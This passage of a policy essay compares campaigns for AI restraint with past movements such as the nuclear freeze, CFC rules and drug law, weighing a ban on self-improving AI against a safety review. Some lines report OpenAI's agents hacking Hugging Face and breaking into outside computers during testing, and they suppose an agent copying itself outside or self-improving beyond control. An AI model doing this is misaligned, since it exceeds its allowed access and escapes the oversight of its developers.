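A real incident may make catastrophe easier to believe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that rated messages moment by moment. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August the firm replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to either side. The firm also changed other parts of the script, so the story may not fully explain the change. Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

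Longer discussion may also change minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent among 89 people at a Harvard talk. But they had chosen to attend, and they started out far more worried than the AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 per cent.

Exaggeration is a risk whatever a campaign's theme. Blue Rose Research (2026) polled 6,594 people in March and found that 57 per cent thought AI was advancing too fast. It also tested a political advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years. ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, objects in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that this figure has no credible basis. Campaigners who ask the public to trust experts are especially vulnerable to such objections.

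The experiments give no strong reason to avoid either subject. A campaign can start with a documented incident and explain how the same behaviour could become catastrophic in a more capable system. But no experiment has yet shown that a message about AI produces lasting political action.

### One halt or many rules

In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) urges AI campaigners to copy the nuclear freeze movement. Randall Forsberg's freeze proposal was simple and ambitious, and it would have bound both superpowers. Lovely argues that these qualities let people without technical training join a debate that specialists had dominated. In 1980, 59 per cent of voters in three Massachusetts state Senate districts backed a freeze, though Reagan carried the same districts. The movement later brought together pacifists, retired admirals, unions and advocates of balanced budgets.

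In late November 2026 a group seeking to halt AI development launched a campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze. Rothman (2026) responded in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* by quoting the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who had called the original freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

The freeze's history supports Lovely's view of how to win public attention, but not the stronger claims some campaigners make. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* tells supporters of an October protest that after the 1982 rally "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". But when American and Soviet negotiators worked out a compromise on medium-range missiles the month after the rally, both governments soon rejected it.

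Krauthammer's verdict is too sweeping if applied to AI, because governments can control the chip supply. But an AI freeze might leave one country permanently ahead, whereas a nuclear freeze would have left both superpowers able to deter an attack.

Detailed rules are easier to pass and enforce, but they are harder to explain, and lobbyists can weaken them one clause at a time. Engagious found that conservatives accepted specific measures, such as an emergency off switch, more readily than "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Supporters of the nuclear freeze also insisted that the Soviet Union join.

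A campaign can demand both a freeze and regulation by Congress, as the October protesters did, according to KQED. A simple demand can bring people in, but campaigners also need a smaller measure that they would accept and that governments can check. Otherwise legislators will write the compromise themselves, as they did when they asked the superpowers to decide "when and how" to freeze their nuclear arsenals.

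### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a common kind of alliance behind regulation. Baptists want a ban on shops selling alcohol on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want the same ban because it closes their competitors. The bootleggers support it quietly, while the Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for it.

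Environmentalists and DuPont formed a similar alliance over CFCs, with a good result. American coal policy shows how such an alliance can go wrong. Rules that followed a 1977 law made new power plants remove a set percentage of the sulphur from their smoke, however clean their coal was. Environmental groups supported this. So did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, because it gave power companies less reason to buy cleaner western coal. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in 1981 that the policy cost billions of dollars more than necessary and could make the air dirtier in some regions.

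Safety rules for AI could protect the leading companies in the same way. A $50 million review adds 1 per cent to the cost of a $5 billion project, but 50 per cent to the cost of a $100 million one. Exempting small developers reduces this problem. The leading companies could also support a rule that permits everything they already plan to do.

Fight for the Future's *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) responded to company leaders who had begun calling for a pause. The digital rights group accepts their warning but distrusts their motives. Refusing all corporate support would be a mistake, because every effective campaign in the comparison had support from at least part of the industry. In several cases that support appeared only after a rule had passed or looked likely, so campaigners should keep up the pressure while they negotiate. A useful test of corporate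 support is whether the proposed rule would stop the companies backing it from doing something they want to do.

Advocates may also find business allies outside the companies that develop AI. Supermarkets defeated Monsanto in Europe, and General Motors helped defeat Ethyl. Banks, hospitals and insurers could lose heavily if AI agents break into computers, so they have a reason to want limits even if no developer does. They might not push for limits, though, because many of them also buy AI.

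### Opponents of data centres

The local votes in November 2026 showed that opponents of data centres can win, while the largest march against advanced AI drew about 1,000 people. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a Second Thoughts piece written soon after the 2023 pause letter, recommends a broad coalition because more capable AI worsens many problems at once.

A company can satisfy some neighbours by building a quieter data centre that uses less water, without making its models any safer. The alliance against GM crops partly broke up when gene editing offered farmers something they wanted. If a campaign takes up every grievance against AI, legislators can also claim to have answered it by dealing with the easiest one.

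Broad coalitions may also lean to one side politically. The 18 partner groups in Irreplaceable's walkout, which included the Sunrise Movement, Women's March and National Nurses United, were mostly progressive. Humans First, a conservative-led group, wants stronger AI safeguards as part of an "America First" platform that includes export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Many of the progressive groups would find the visa restrictions hard to accept.

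The two sides could still support the same bill. In a choice experiment on AI rules, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found only modest differences between left and right over whether government or companies should regulate. A temporary alliance for one measure, such as mandatory incident reports, therefore looks safer than a merger. Each group can keep its own aims, and campaigners focused on catastrophic risk can decide in advance which safety provisions they will not trade away.

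### Disruptive protest

Most research on disruptive protest is about causes other than AI. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in experiments published in 2020 that extreme tactics, such as blocking roads, made people less sympathetic to the protesters. But the protesters may still help their movement's moderate groups. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this "radical flank effect" in 2022 with 2,772 people, using descriptions of animal rights and climate groups. People supported a moderate group more after reading about a radical one, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison.

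The effect in those experiments came from radical tactics rather than radical aims, so a demand to ban superintelligence may not by itself make safety reviews look moderate.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory by surveying about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. The increase is small, and a UN climate conference in the same month may have contributed to it.

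Violence is much riskier. Omar Wasow compared American counties near civil rights protests in the 1960s and found that peaceful protests increased the Democratic vote, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans. He concluded that the violence probably helped Richard Nixon win the 1968 election.

Disruption has a more direct effect when the protesters do work that the company needs, as Hollywood's screenwriters did. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* credits protests by Google workers with making the company give up Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI in drone warfare. If leading AI researchers refused to work, they might have more effect than a blockade because companies would struggle to replace them, though a few resignations would probably not be enough.

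### Preparing before a crisis

Senators introduced a bill to strengthen American drug law in 1933, and it stalled for years. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid and killed more than 100 people. The deaths gave legislators a reason to act on the existing bill, and Congress passed it the next year with a new requirement that companies show a drug to be safe before selling it.

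AI campaigners could likewise draft laws in advance for several kinds of incident, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid or an agent that copies itself to outside computers. But a ready draft can also let a bad law pass in a panic. Six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance and drew partly on proposals Congress had earlier declined to pass. Public criticism of a draft before a crisis would reduce that danger.

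Money for grassroots groups has a shorter deadline if the time for slowing AI is running out, as Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*. Gates founded one such group and so has a stake in the argument. The other preparations are more technical:

- **Substitutes.** Public money could pay for narrow systems, or for designs such as Yoshua Bengio's AI without goals, as subsidies did for solar power. Safety research can also speed up the main technology, however. Training on human feedback made chatbots better behaved and also much easier to sell.
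- **Verification.** The United States began a large earthquake-detection programme around 1960 to help it recognise underground nuclear tests. The results came too late for the 1963 treaty but helped later negotiators. Research on checking AI chips would be useful under almost any agreement.
- **The cost of refusing.** Treaty members could refuse to sell chips and chip-making machines to countries that stay out, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs. This would not work without the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

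The weaker the verification of a joint halt, the larger the penalty for breaking it must be. In the earlier example with a 10 per cent risk, a country that secretly broke the halt came out 10 units ahead. To deter cheating, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must exceed 10. A penalty of 11 units is enough if inspectors would catch the country 95 per cent of the time, but it has to be at least 33 if they would catch it only 31 per cent of the time.

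### Two demands compared

Representative Greg Casar's priority is a ban on AI that builds better AI. We assume the law would forbid developers from letting AI systems design and train their successors without human direction. The alternative is a mandatory safety review, in which officials would test the most capable models and could block their release. The two demands meet the eight conditions to different degrees.

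| Condition | Ban on AI that builds better AI | Safety review before release |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | Absent: nobody has seen runaway improvement | Partial: officials can test for dangerous abilities |
| Focusing event | Absent: the 2026 incidents were of another kind | Partial: the incidents showed why testing matters |
| Expert agreement | Partial | Partial |
| Substitute | Partial: people can direct the research, more slowly | Present: customers can keep using approved models |
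| Industry alignment | Absent: developers expect automated research to keep them ahead | Partial: the leaders already test their models |
| Few producers | Present | Present |
| Verifiability | Absent: outsiders cannot see who directs an experiment | Present: a public release is visible |
| Low cost of acting first | Absent: a rival could continue | Partial: a country can set terms for its own market |

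All the effective campaigns had, at least in part, substitutes, industry alignment, verifiability and a bearable burden on whoever acted first. The review meets all four conditions at least partly, while the ban meets only the first. Such a review can also prevent harm. Under the 1938 American drug law, an official delayed approval of thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere.

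A drug does little harm before patients take it, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into outside computers during testing. A review before release would come too late to prevent such break-ins, and it would let a company use an unreleased model to build the next one. The 1963 nuclear test ban left a similar gap by allowing underground tests.

A review could cover more of the danger if developers had to pass it before large training runs and before using a powerful model internally, but compliance would be harder to verify and developers would probably resist it more. California's governor vetoed the stricter 2024 bill after leading companies opposed it, so the partial score for industry alignment may not hold for a review that could block training or use.

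The Rome Declaration, described in the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, takes a middle position. It calls for preventing fully automated self-improvement that nobody can monitor and, if necessary, halt, which would let developers continue if they could prove they had that control. If the historical pattern holds, a campaign would do best to seek the review first and write it so that legislators can extend it to internal use. But if self-improvement could run out of control within a year or two, starting with the review would be too slow, and the ban would be worth pursuing despite its poor odds.

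### Whether analogies can guide a campaign

All this advice assumes that past campaigns resemble the one over AI. People often choose the comparison that supports what they already want. Coral's *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* calls the analogy with nuclear weapons, which suggests control, counterproductive and prefers one with a publicly funded scientific project, which suggests investment.

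Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested the value of analogies in 2007 by asking experts to predict how eight real conflicts had ended. Unaided experts were right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. Experts who listed similar cases and rated how similar they were were right 46 per cent of the time. Systematic comparison therefore seems to help, but experts who used it were still wrong more than half the time. AI may be even harder to predict by analogy, because none of the seven technologies could do research or act by itself.

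### The case against restraint

Some critics think campaigning for restraint is a mistake even if it succeeds. A halt would delay medical and scientific benefits and might hand the lead to a less careful developer. Chips and methods could also improve during a halt, so progress would jump when it ended.

The German campaign against nuclear power gives this view some support. It succeeded, but Germany replaced much of the power from its closed reactors by burning fossil fuels. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the resulting air pollution killed about 1,100 more people a year.

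Whether a halt to AI development is worthwhile depends on how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cause 1,000 units of harm and a two-year halt would cause 20, the halt is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. Researchers would have to use the time to make AI safer, and nobody can yet measure how much safer two years would make it.

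Governments can lift a halt that proves unnecessary, but they don't always do so quickly. American officials relaxed the recombinant DNA rules within three years of issuing them, as evidence of safety came in. Europe still restricts GM crops decades after its moratorium began. A law that halts AI development could therefore include an end date and state what evidence would justify lifting or extending the halt.
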